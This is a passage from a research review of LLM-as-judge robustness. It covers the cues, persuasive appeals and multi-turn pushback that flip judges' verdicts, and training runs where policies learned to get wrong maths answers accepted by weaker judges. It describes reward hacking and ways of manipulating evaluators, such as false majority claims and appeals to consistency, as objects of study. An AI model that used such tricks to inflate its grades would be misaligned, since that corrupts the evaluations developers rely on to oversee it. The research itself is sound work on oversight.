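| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| Claimed majority opinion | 43.6% | 8.8% | 15.1% | 19.5% |
| Phrase imitating second thoughts | 13.5% | 8.5% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| Author of the better answer states a gender | 16.3% | 18.9% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
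| Author of the better answer states a race | 21.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% | 12.7% |

The influence of specific-sounding detail, cited authorities and a confident tone declines most clearly as judges become more capable. Length also has much less influence than it did on GPT-3.5, but it still overturned 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts. The decline is less consistent for formatting and majority opinion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most robust overall of the 11 judges of this type, yet more than a fifth of its correct verdicts flipped when the worse answer had nicer formatting. Judges show no clear improvement in resisting statements about the author's identity or phrases that imitate second thoughts. These cues affected GPT-3.5 less to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

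The flip rate overstates how much the cues harm strong judges. Across all 12 cues, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right, for a net loss of 93 verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points of accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of about 22 points. Much of the flipping in strong judges may come from close calls that can go either way when the wording changes. On this benchmark, the cues' combined effect on strong judges is small, although a single cue can still matter.

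#### Size trends in two types of judge

The judges in the table are generative, meaning they write their verdicts as text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tested seven discriminative judges, which are fine-tuned to output only a numerical score. Developers often use these as reward models. The best two had a flip rate of 11.4%, similar to the best generative judges, and the worst had 26.6%. Size can't explain the gap, because all seven have about 8 billion parameters. Accuracy can't explain it either, because two of the judges based on Llama 3.1 were right on 83.0% and 83.1% of the original pairs but had flip rates of 11.4% and 23.3%. The researchers credit larger and cleaner training data for the lower rate.

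To study size directly, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to resist the cues. The flip rate fell noticeably with size among the generative judges, while among the discriminative judges it was low at every size and fluctuated only slightly. Both types became more accurate as they grew. Because all of these judges were trained to resist the cues, the trend shows how well larger models learn to do so, but not whether they resist better without that training.

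The training may also have taught the judges to mark down whichever answer a cue favours, rather than to ignore the cue. The 7-billion-parameter generative judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs with cues, and the discriminative judge of the same size was right on 75.5% and 80.5%. Judges that ignored the cues should score about the same on both sets. In the training data, the cue normally favours the worse answer, so a judge can gain accuracy by marking that answer down. Such a judge might also mark down a correct answer that happens to be long or to cite an authority.

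### Personas in the judge's instructions

A cue can also appear in the judge's own instructions. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied 16 judges with at most 14 billion parameters and gave five of them six personas, such as a strict or a lenient grader. The judges compared solutions with a correct answer and gave 64,824 verdicts under each persona.

With direct verdicts, accuracy varied across the personas by only 0.08 percentage points for Qwen3 14B and 0.55 points for Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy varied by 10.5 points, almost entirely because the lenient persona cut it from 86.8% to 76.6%. Laddha and colleagues suggest that this persona led the model to judge whether an attempt was reasonable and so to accept wrong answers, but they report accuracy rather than FPR. Phi-4-mini has less than half as many parameters as the Llama model,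 yet its accuracy varied by only 1.1 points. Resistance therefore varies with model family at least as much as with size.

Reasoning had mixed effects. It increased Phi-4-mini's variation from 1.1 to 11.7 points, because the strict persona cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%. The researchers think this persona led the judge to doubt correct answers, which is the opposite of being fooled into accepting wrong ones. Reasoning reduced the variation for Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

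These results have little bearing on attacks from a policy, which controls only the answer, not the judge's instructions. They are more relevant to developers, because asking some judges to be generous may change how easily they accept wrong answers.

### Whether reasoning protects a judge

Three studies compare reasoning and direct-verdict judges on surface cues, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reasoning makes judges more robust. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reasoning helps on factual questions but not on matters of preference. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team as the second, concludes that reasoning models are more easily swayed by text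 that imitates reasoning.

Jayarao and colleagues make the cleanest comparison because they tested the same model, Qwen3 4B, with reasoning on and off. They measured the share of its verdicts that stayed the same after they added a cue to a pair of answers. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, reasoning raised this share from 73.9% to 83.5%. When they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, it rose from 86.6% to 91.8%. When they added a label that named the author as a well-known model or a human expert, it rose only from 91.2% to 93.2%.

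The gains were largest on problems whose answers a judge can check. Under the majority claim, consistency rose from 84.5% to 95.5% on reasoning problems but only from 92.2% to 93.4% on ordinary chat. A judge that sticks to a wrong verdict also counts as consistent, so higher consistency does not necessarily mean more correct verdicts. The test covers only one small model.

#### Majority and authority claims

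Wang, Lou and colleagues compared two reasoning models with related non-reasoning models. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 with R1-Llama, a 70-billion-parameter model based on it and trained on R1's outputs. They also tested GPT-4o. Each judge chose between answers in four sets of preference pairs and four sets of factual multiple-choice questions, with and without a false claim that a majority or an authority supported a wrong option. The table shows their published changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets of each kind.

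| Judge | Majority claim, preference | Majority claim, factual | Authority claim, preference | Authority claim, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| R1-Llama (reasoning) | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |

Wang, Lou and colleagues report that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims. On preference pairs, their figures suggest that reasoning models are more robust than other models, although the paper says they are not. The reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning relative in seven of eight comparisons. It still lost a great deal, and GPT-4o lost much less without reasoning. Model family mattered more than whether the model reasoned.

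The effect of each claim depends on the task. A false majority lowered accuracy mainly on preference pairs, where a judge has no fact to check and may reasonably treat other people's opinions as evidence. A false authority lowered it mainly on factual questions, where an expert's opinion would normally be good evidence. On those questions, R1 lost about half as much accuracy as V3, but R1-Llama lost more than Llama 3.3. Authority cues have little effect on strong judges in JudgeBiasBench, but it uses preference pairs, so its low rates don't show that strong judges have stopped deferring to authority on factual questions.

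Small differences in this study mean little, because even without any cue, R1-Llama answered 37% of the maths questions correctly in one experiment and 57% in another.

#### Text that imitates reasoning

Wang, Tang and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5, on two kinds of imitation reasoning. One is a short phrase between two options that suggests someone is reconsidering, and the wrong option always comes second. The other is a made-up argument for the wrong option, placed after both options, which is closer to persuasion than to a surface cue.

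The short phrases cut accuracy by as much as 10 to 15% on preference pairs and by roughly 2 to 9% on factual questions. OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.79 to 0.65 on preference pairs but stayed accurate on factual questions. On average, models without reasoning kept about 10% more of their verdicts than reasoning models did. Reasoning models resisted the made-up arguments better than other models on factual questions but worse on preference pairs. A brief assertion that the wrong option was right did the most harm. On preference pairs, reasoning models kept 40% of their verdicts after such an assertion, compared with 60% after a longer passage that imitated self-correction.

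The researchers read the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and found that it repeated phrases from the inserted text almost word for word. They found fewer expressions of doubt with the short phrases. Reasoning models may give extra weight to whatever follows a pause for thought because they have learned from many texts in which a conclusion comes after such a pause. Wang, Lou and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why the DeepSeek models often favour the last option.

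The evidence that reasoning models are generally worse at resisting imitated reasoning is mixed. A similar phrase in JudgeBiasBench flipped 8.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 11.4% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 33.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, which doesn't have a reasoning mode. In Wang, Tang and colleagues' own data, GPT-5 was among the most robust models. Much of the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models comes from smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, which improved little between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while the Qwen2.5 models improved steadily with size. The weakness may therefore come from how developers trained those smaller DeepSeek-R1 models.

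The measure may also exaggerate the gap because it counts every changed verdict, including any caused by the randomness the researchers allowed in the models' output. A judge would change some verdicts on a second run even without a cue, and a long chain of thought gives that randomness more chances to alter the result.

#### How the findings fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are separated by cue, task and model. Reasoning helps most when the judge can check the answer and the cue only distracts from it, as with padding on a maths problem. It helps less when there is nothing to check, because the judge can then reason its way to agreeing with the majority. Text that looks like reasoning is a risk for some models because it can become part of the judge's own chain of thought. In the test with near-empty responses, reasoning made Qwen2.5 7B much easier to fool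 on the problems it could solve, apparently because the model checked the reference instead of the response.

Warning the judge about a cue has equally uneven effects. Wang, Lou and colleagues added instructions to ignore popular opinion and verify claims of authority. When the prompt included a false majority claim, average accuracy rose from 47% to 66% on the preference pairs they chose for this test but fell from 50% to 48% on chemistry questions. Wang, Tang and colleagues found the reverse when they warned judges about the short phrases that imitate reasoning. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10% on chemistry questions, but the warnings brought no consistent gain on preference pairs and sometimes lowered accuracy there.

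## Persuasive wording and repeated pushback

A stock phrase or an "expert" label can sway a judge without giving a reason for a higher score, whereas a persuasive appeal gives one, such as that the judge approved similar work before or that the writer tried hard. Such an appeal should work only on a judge that can follow it. Stronger models understand language better, so they might be easier to persuade even as crude cues lose their effect.

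The evidence is mixed. Elaborate arguments do gain some extra force against capable models, but those models usually give way less often overall.

### Appeals written into wrong answers

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong maths solutions. GPT-4o wrote the solutions, with deliberate errors, for up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level problems. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with no reference answer and no written reasoning, and then scored it again with persuasive wording added.

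Two of the seven kinds of appeal were claims that an expert or a majority approved of the solution. Three others were flattery of the judge, pleas for pity, and requests for a good score in return for the writer's effort (reciprocity). The other two were claims that a logical model would naturally agree (identity) and that the judge had given similar solutions high marks (consistency).

For the four judges in the main results, appeals to reciprocity raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, appeals to consistency in 22, and appeals to pity in only 7. The effects were small. Where appeals to consistency raised scores, the average increase was 3.55%, or roughly a tenth of a point, and the largest increase for any of these judges was 8%. Combining appeals had a larger effect, with consistency and identity together raising the scores from Qwen2.5 14B by 5.8% to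 10.6%.

A judge's baseline leniency affects its scores more than persuasive appeals do. Without an appeal, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong solutions about 4.1 out of 5 on average and GPT-4o gave them about 3.0, a gap several times larger than the score change from almost any appeal.

#### The effect of size

Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably safer. Appeals raised the scores given by Llama 3.1 70B in 25 of 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, compared with 18 for Llama 3.1 8B. They also worked slightly more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini (14 times versus 11), and when they worked, they raised GPT-4o's scores by more.

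The GPT-4o comparison is weak evidence that better models are easier to persuade, because most appeals backfired with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Averaged over all 42 combinations, the appeals lowered the scores GPT-4o gave by about 0.7% and those GPT-4o mini gave by about 1%. Claiming majority support lowered GPT-4o's scores on every benchmark.

The Qwen2.5 models allow a comparison across five sizes. The table shows the published score changes for two of the appeals, averaged over the six benchmarks.

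| Qwen2.5 judge | Claimed expert approval | Appeal to consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +8.6% | +3.7% |
| 3 billion | +5.4% | +8.5% |
| 7 billion | +3.4% | +7.9% |
| 14 billion | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| 72 billion | +0.9% | +4.0% |

The claim of expert approval, which is close to a simple label, sways judges steadily less as they get larger. The appeal to consistency sways the 3-billion-parameter model more than the smallest one, as we would expect if a judge has to understand the appeal to be swayed by it. The effect then weakens with size, except that the 72-billion model is easier to sway than the 14-billion one. These results come from a single model family, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

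#### What the extra marks mean

The scoring test used only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show whether the appeals also raise the scores of correct ones. If they do, the judge might still tell correct solutions from wrong ones about as well as before. In a smaller test, Qwen2.5 14B compared two solutions to the same problem. Adding the consistency appeal to one solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%, mostly by turning ties into wins. The other solution's win rate went from 41% to 40.5%.

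Like the near-empty answers, these appeals point to different errors rather than subtler ones, although the mathematical mistakes underneath may be well hidden.

Instructing the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals, such as those to consistency and pity, but not those to identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it easier to persuade, because it repeated the persuasive wording in its own justification. Hwang and colleagues tried these defences on only one judge and one benchmark.

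### Whether understanding helps the persuader

Hwang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be easier to sway because they understand persuasive language better. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, though their models answered multiple-choice questions rather than grading other models' work. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user pushed for a wrong option over three turns, either just repeating it or adding an argument for it.

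GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abandoned 32% of their correct answers when challenged with a bare assertion and 41% when the challenge included evidence. For seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the share fell slightly, from 76% to 74%. Adding evidence therefore made the challenge more effective only against the models that were better able to follow it. Even with evidence, though, those models gave way far less often than the small models did to a bare assertion.

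However, small models don't always ignore arguments. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) challenged eight models with either another model's answer alone or its full reasoning. On average, models abandoned a correct answer 16% of the time when shown only the other answer, and 45% of the time when shown full reasoning for a wrong answer. The rate rose for all eight models. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest, abandoned 66.5% of its correct answers after reading the full reasoning, compared with 23.5% for GPT-4.1. Weak models were more likely to be challenged by a stronger one, which may explain part of that gap.

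These results suggest that understanding an argument can make a model more likely to accept it, but a model that understands more is also better at finding reasons to reject it.

### Pushback after the verdict

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tests how LLM judges respond when someone disputes their verdicts. Nine judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each completed 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a response was unsafe or whether a model had written a text. The researchers then argued against each verdict for up to ten turns.

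Some of this pushback was scripted and expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, appealed to expertise or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest test, another LLM read the conversation and adapted each message to try to change the judge's mind.

This adversarial persuader changed 62% to 91% of verdicts, depending on the task. Those figures are higher partly because they count a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. On average, about half of the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn. The paper gives a range of 25% to 71% for fixed pushback, but that range matches only the false consensus results on tasks with two possible verdicts. The fixed counterargument changed as few as 2% of verdicts on one task.

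#### Stable judges that are easy to move

Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable of the nine judges when nobody argued with it. It changed only 2% of its verdicts when the researchers reran the prompt, inserted random text or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Under sustained pressure, it changed 44%, the fourth-highest rate. The reasoning version of Grok-4.1 was the least stable in the neutral tests, changing 9% of its verdicts, but the most stable under pressure, changing 19%. Rerunning a judge to check its consistency is therefore a poor test of whether it can be persuaded.

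More capable models had no clear advantage. Gemini 3 Flash kept 80% of its verdicts and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 79%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Opus both kept 51%. GPT-5.2 kept 70%, more than the newer GPT-5.4, which kept 59%.

Reasoning may explain more of the variation. The three steadiest judges were the only ones that reasoned before answering, because the researchers left reasoning off for the OpenAI and Claude models. Grok-4.1, the only model tested both ways, kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning and 65% without. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which had models try to persuade one another, also found that reasoning generally made them harder to persuade. Claude 4.6 Opus might therefore be steadier with reasoning.

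#### Whether the new verdicts were right

On the five datasets with trusted labels, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under fixed pushback moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under the adversarial persuader.

These figures show that pressure lowered accuracy, but not that the judges preferred bad arguments. The persuader always opposed the judge's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. If a judge starts out right on 60% of items and then changes verdicts at random, 60% of its changes will be for the worse.

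The researchers also chose borderline items. Fixed pushback changed 18% to 29% of verdicts on the borderline sample, compared with 12% to 20% on an ordinary sample from one safety dataset. The adversarial persuader changed about 70% of verdicts in both samples. Verdicts were more likely to change when the nine judges had initially disagreed, so some of the changes reflect questions that are hard to settle.

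#### How much this matters for ordinary judges

Most LLM judges give one verdict and receive no reply, and a policy in training usually can't argue back. Kim and Khashabi compared conversation with judging by presenting the same counterargument either as a user's reply or alongside the model's original answer, with an instruction to pick the more accurate of the two. Seven of the eight models accepted the counterargument more often in conversation. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers after a user's reply but only 13.4% when it compared the two answers side by side. GPT-4o mini was the exception, abandoning 26.8% after a reply and 35.7% in the side-by-side comparison.

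Rates from long conversations therefore probably overstate the risk for a judge that gives a single verdict. They are more relevant when someone can contest the verdict, as in an appeal against a moderation decision.

A model's resistance to pushback also depends on more than its ability. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models with eight rounds of pushback after correct answers. Eight of the models kept their answers more consistently than GPT-4o, an older model without built-in reasoning. Claude 4.5 was the exception, although it had the highest initial accuracy, at 94.9%. Its accuracy during the pushback averaged 86.3%, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

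### Judges that hear both sides

A judge that never changes its verdict may still be a poor one. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) study this problem in law, where a judge must consider both parties' arguments without simply siding with the better speaker. They used 15 real appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in all of which the human judges had disagreed.

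Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. Twenty judge configurations then read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, and chose a winner. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should win about half the time if advocate quality makes no difference. The advocate effect in the table is the average distance from that 50% win rate.

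The next column shows how often the verdict changed when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. For the last two columns, each judge first decided the case without arguments and then read an argument for the side it had ruled against, either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to its own verdict.

| Judge | Advocate effect | Changed by reversing the order | Changed by a one-sided argument | Changed when also shown its own verdict |
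|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 11.0 points | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 10.8 points | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 10.3 points | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Magistral Small | 10.9 points | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 8.9 points | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 19.5 points | 26% | 93% | 69% |

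GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning gives unstable verdicts, even though its advocate effect is the smallest of all 20 configurations. Reversing the order changed 58% of its verdicts, about as many as tossing a coin would, and one-sided arguments also changed most of them. Almost any argument seems to sway it, so the stronger of two arguments has little advantage. Magistral Small has a milder version of the same problem. Gemini and GPT-5.1 have advocate effects similar to Magistral's, but they mostly keep their verdicts when given only the opposing argument.

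Larger models from the closed developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) resisted one-sided arguments much better than the same developers' smaller models. In a fresh prompt, such arguments changed 7% to 19% of the larger models' verdicts and 29% to 82% of the smaller models'. Size alone was not enough, since the arguments changed 74% to 93% of verdicts from the large open models, which came from DeepSeek and Qwen. Reasoning helped only slightly and inconsistently.

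All four Claude configurations gave way 31 to 59 percentage points more often when the argument was presented as a reply to their own verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models can acquire in training. Sycophancy would also fit the results for Claude 4.5 and Claude 4.6 Opus under repeated pushback. If it is the cause, the weakness may lie in how these models treat a user who disagrees rather than in how well they assess arguments, and presenting both sides in a fresh prompt should reduce it.

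These cases have no agreed answer, so the study can't show whether persuasion improved the verdicts. There is some evidence that the judges responded to legal content. In all eight match-ups, advocates that had seen a summary of the real arguments beat identical advocates that hadn't, though usually by a small margin. But LLM judges and people may value different things in an argument. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments.

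### Robustness and insensitivity

A robust judge rejects bad arguments but accepts good ones, while an insensitive judge responds to both similarly. To tell them apart, researchers can measure how often valid corrections fix a model's wrong answers and subtract how often misleading arguments overturn its right ones. This difference is analogous to a judge's discrimination.

Tan and colleagues report both rates after three turns of persuasion, for models answering difficult knowledge questions. The differences in the last column are calculated from their figures.

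| Model | Valid corrections accepted | Misleading arguments accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 34.2 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 71.3% | 25.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 96.6% | 2.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained only to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 7.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to resist and to accept | 89.4% | 73.5% | 15.9 points |

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as somewhat stubborn because it accepted fewer corrections than the smaller models, but it was the best of these models at telling corrections from misleading arguments. The unmodified Llama model accepted almost everything, so its acceptance of a correction was little evidence that the correction was right.

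The message that changes the most answers isn't necessarily the most helpful one. When Kim and Khashabi had a user simply assert that the answer should be a particular option, models switched to it 84.5% of the time, and the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers lost by 17.1 points. With the side-by-side comparison, models switched 43.6% of the time, but that gap was larger, at 24.6 points.

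When Tan and colleagues trained Llama only to reject misleading arguments, it also stopped accepting most valid corrections. Adding examples of valid corrections to the training kept the model open to them but made it much less resistant to misleading arguments. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had earlier used a similar mixture on trivia questions. Developers who train a judge to resist manipulative answers risk making it reject valid corrections too, and a test that contains only manipulative answers would not reveal this.

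## Training a policy against judges of different sizes

Researchers wrote the cues and appeals in most of the tests above, but a policy in training has to discover for itself what raises the judge's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the judge's size affects the result. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human opinion, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then optimised a policy against each small model. The small model's score kept rising, but the true score, which came from the large model, rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed d × (α − β × log d), where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. α was about the same for all the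 small models, but β, which causes the decline, shrank steadily as they grew, so larger reward models were safer to optimise against. The policy's size mattered much less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters ended up with almost the same gap between the two scores.

### Judge ability or the lead over the policy

A larger judge may be harder to fool because it is a better judge, or because it is further ahead of the policy it grades. Wang calls the second explanation the gap account. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the chance of successful oversight as a function of the capabilities of the overseer and the system it oversees. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that judge hacking sped up when they further weakened a judge that was already weaker than the policy. The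 distinction matters because developers tend to improve judges and policies together, which gives little protection if only the judge's lead counts.

Training one policy against judges of several sizes can't settle the question, because a larger judge also has a larger lead over the policy. Wang therefore trained two policies against several judges, so that some combinations had similar leads but different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems before this training. The eight judges came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo-2 families. They stayed frozen and gave direct verdicts without a reference answer. The reward was an estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, based on how strongly the judge preferred "Yes" to "No". Wang did 42 training runs across 12 combinations. Each run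 used 64 answers per step and no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

For each combination, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. Differences in the starting FPR therefore reflect how well the judges tell answers apart, rather than how lenient they are. The main measure is the fooled fraction,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the FPR before training. h is 0 if the FPR has not changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the FPR rose from 0.161 to 0.47, so h = 0.309 / 0.839 = 0.37.

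The onset is the step at which h first reaches a threshold of 0.3 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is h over steps 101 to 150. The table gives averages over two to four runs per combination.

| Judge | Policy | AUC at start | FPR at start | Onset (steps) | Plateau h | FPR at plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
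| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 17 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.22 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 34 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 23 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
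| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 13 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge did best, with a final FPR of 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.76 to 0.99 for the others. It still ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers. Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to plateau at a lower FPR, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

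Within each family, the larger judge also had a lower plateau, although the difference between the two OLMo judges may be due to chance. Size predicts the plateau poorly across families. With the smaller policy, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). AUC doesn't fully explain these differences. Llama 8B, OLMo 7B and Qwen 3B started with almost the same AUC on that policy's answers, between 0.83 and 0.84, but their plateaus ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. Wang searched for a better predictor and settled on one before testing it on three new judges, but it did no better than AUC.

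#### Testing the gap account

Wang measured a judge's lead as its AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both on a log-odds scale. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge led the smaller policy by 2.40, while the 7-billion-parameter judge led the larger policy by 1.49. The gap account therefore predicts that the 3-billion-parameter judge should take at least as long to be fooled. Instead, h reached 0.3 after 17 steps with that judge and after 45 with the 7-billion-parameter one, and it plateaued at 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. The result was in the same direction for a second pair of combinations that Wang had also chosen in advance.

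These comparisons suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy, but twelve combinations are too few to separate the two statistically. Only the Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters was smaller than its policy. It graded the larger policy and solved about as many problems as that policy did. Training went much as it did with the Qwen2.5 judge of 1.5 billion parameters, with an onset after 18 steps instead of 17. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy, the case Kenton and colleagues studied.

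#### What the policies learned

Judge approval rose, but no combination's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy was the same at the end of training as at the start. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and to 2% under the smallest OLMo judge.

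Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, for example from 50% to 72% for the larger policy under the 7-billion-parameter judge. Wang checked four such increases partway through training and found that they came mostly from less random sampling. The policies gave their most likely answer more consistently, but that answer was not correct any more often.

As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so this training method can improve it. The difference from the judge rewards is modest, however, because the best of those runs gained almost 4 points on average at their peak. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the answer key, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve under them. The weakest judges probably did cause its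 collapse, since it ended at 32% when trained with the answer key.

### The errors that passed

In one example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about how many pictures three children drew in total. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

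Anyone who repeats the addition will find the mistake in seconds, so it isn't subtle. A reader who skims the solution could still miss it, because every earlier step is right. By comparison, an answer that passed the 3-billion-parameter judge gave 3 × 2000 − 500 as 550, left out a doubling stated in the problem and got the name of a city wrong.

Two examples can't establish a trend, so Wang had a language model read 20 accepted answers from each combination and record the first error in each answer. The automatic answer checker had marked all of these answers wrong. The counts below combine both policies.

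| First error | Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | Qwen2.5 3B judge | Qwen2.5 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan, such as a missing step | 25 | 26 | 15 |
| Arithmetic slip | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Misread number or relation | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| None (answer correct or arguably correct) | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Arithmetic slips were about as common under the strongest judge as under the weakest. They made up 9 of 32 errors under the 7-billion-parameter judge and 10 of 40 under the 1.5-billion-parameter one, excluding answers that were correct or arguably correct. If stronger judges let through only subtler errors, slips should become rare, because a reader can check a sum without thinking about the rest of the problem. The result fits the hypothesis that stronger judges let through fewer errors of every kind. If these proportions held later in training, the weakest Qwen judge would accept about 25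 slips per 100 wrong answers, and the strongest about 11.

The samples are small, so the difference between two judges has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The judges also answer immediately, so they can't write out the sum again, which may reduce the benefit a larger model gets from its skill at arithmetic.

The 8 correct or arguably correct answers had been marked wrong. Five were correct, but the answer checker picked up the wrong number, for example reading "240 oysters in 2 hours" as 2. The other three followed a reasonable reading of the problem that differed from the answer key's. Such cases inflate the FPR of a good judge most, because it accepts fewer real errors. Correcting the checker's mistakes lowers the plateau for the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge from 0.41 to 0.37, and changes the other plateaus by less than 0.01.

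#### Whether the errors fool another judge

Wang also tested Llama-3.2 3B, which had not been used to train the policies, on wrong answers that judges had accepted in the Qwen runs, and calculated h for it. For answers that had passed the weakest Qwen judge, h was 0.05 for the smaller policy and −0.18 for the larger one. Llama therefore accepted the smaller policy's answers about as often as that policy's original wrong answers, and the larger policy's less often. For answers that had passed the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges, h ranged from 0.07 to 0.36.

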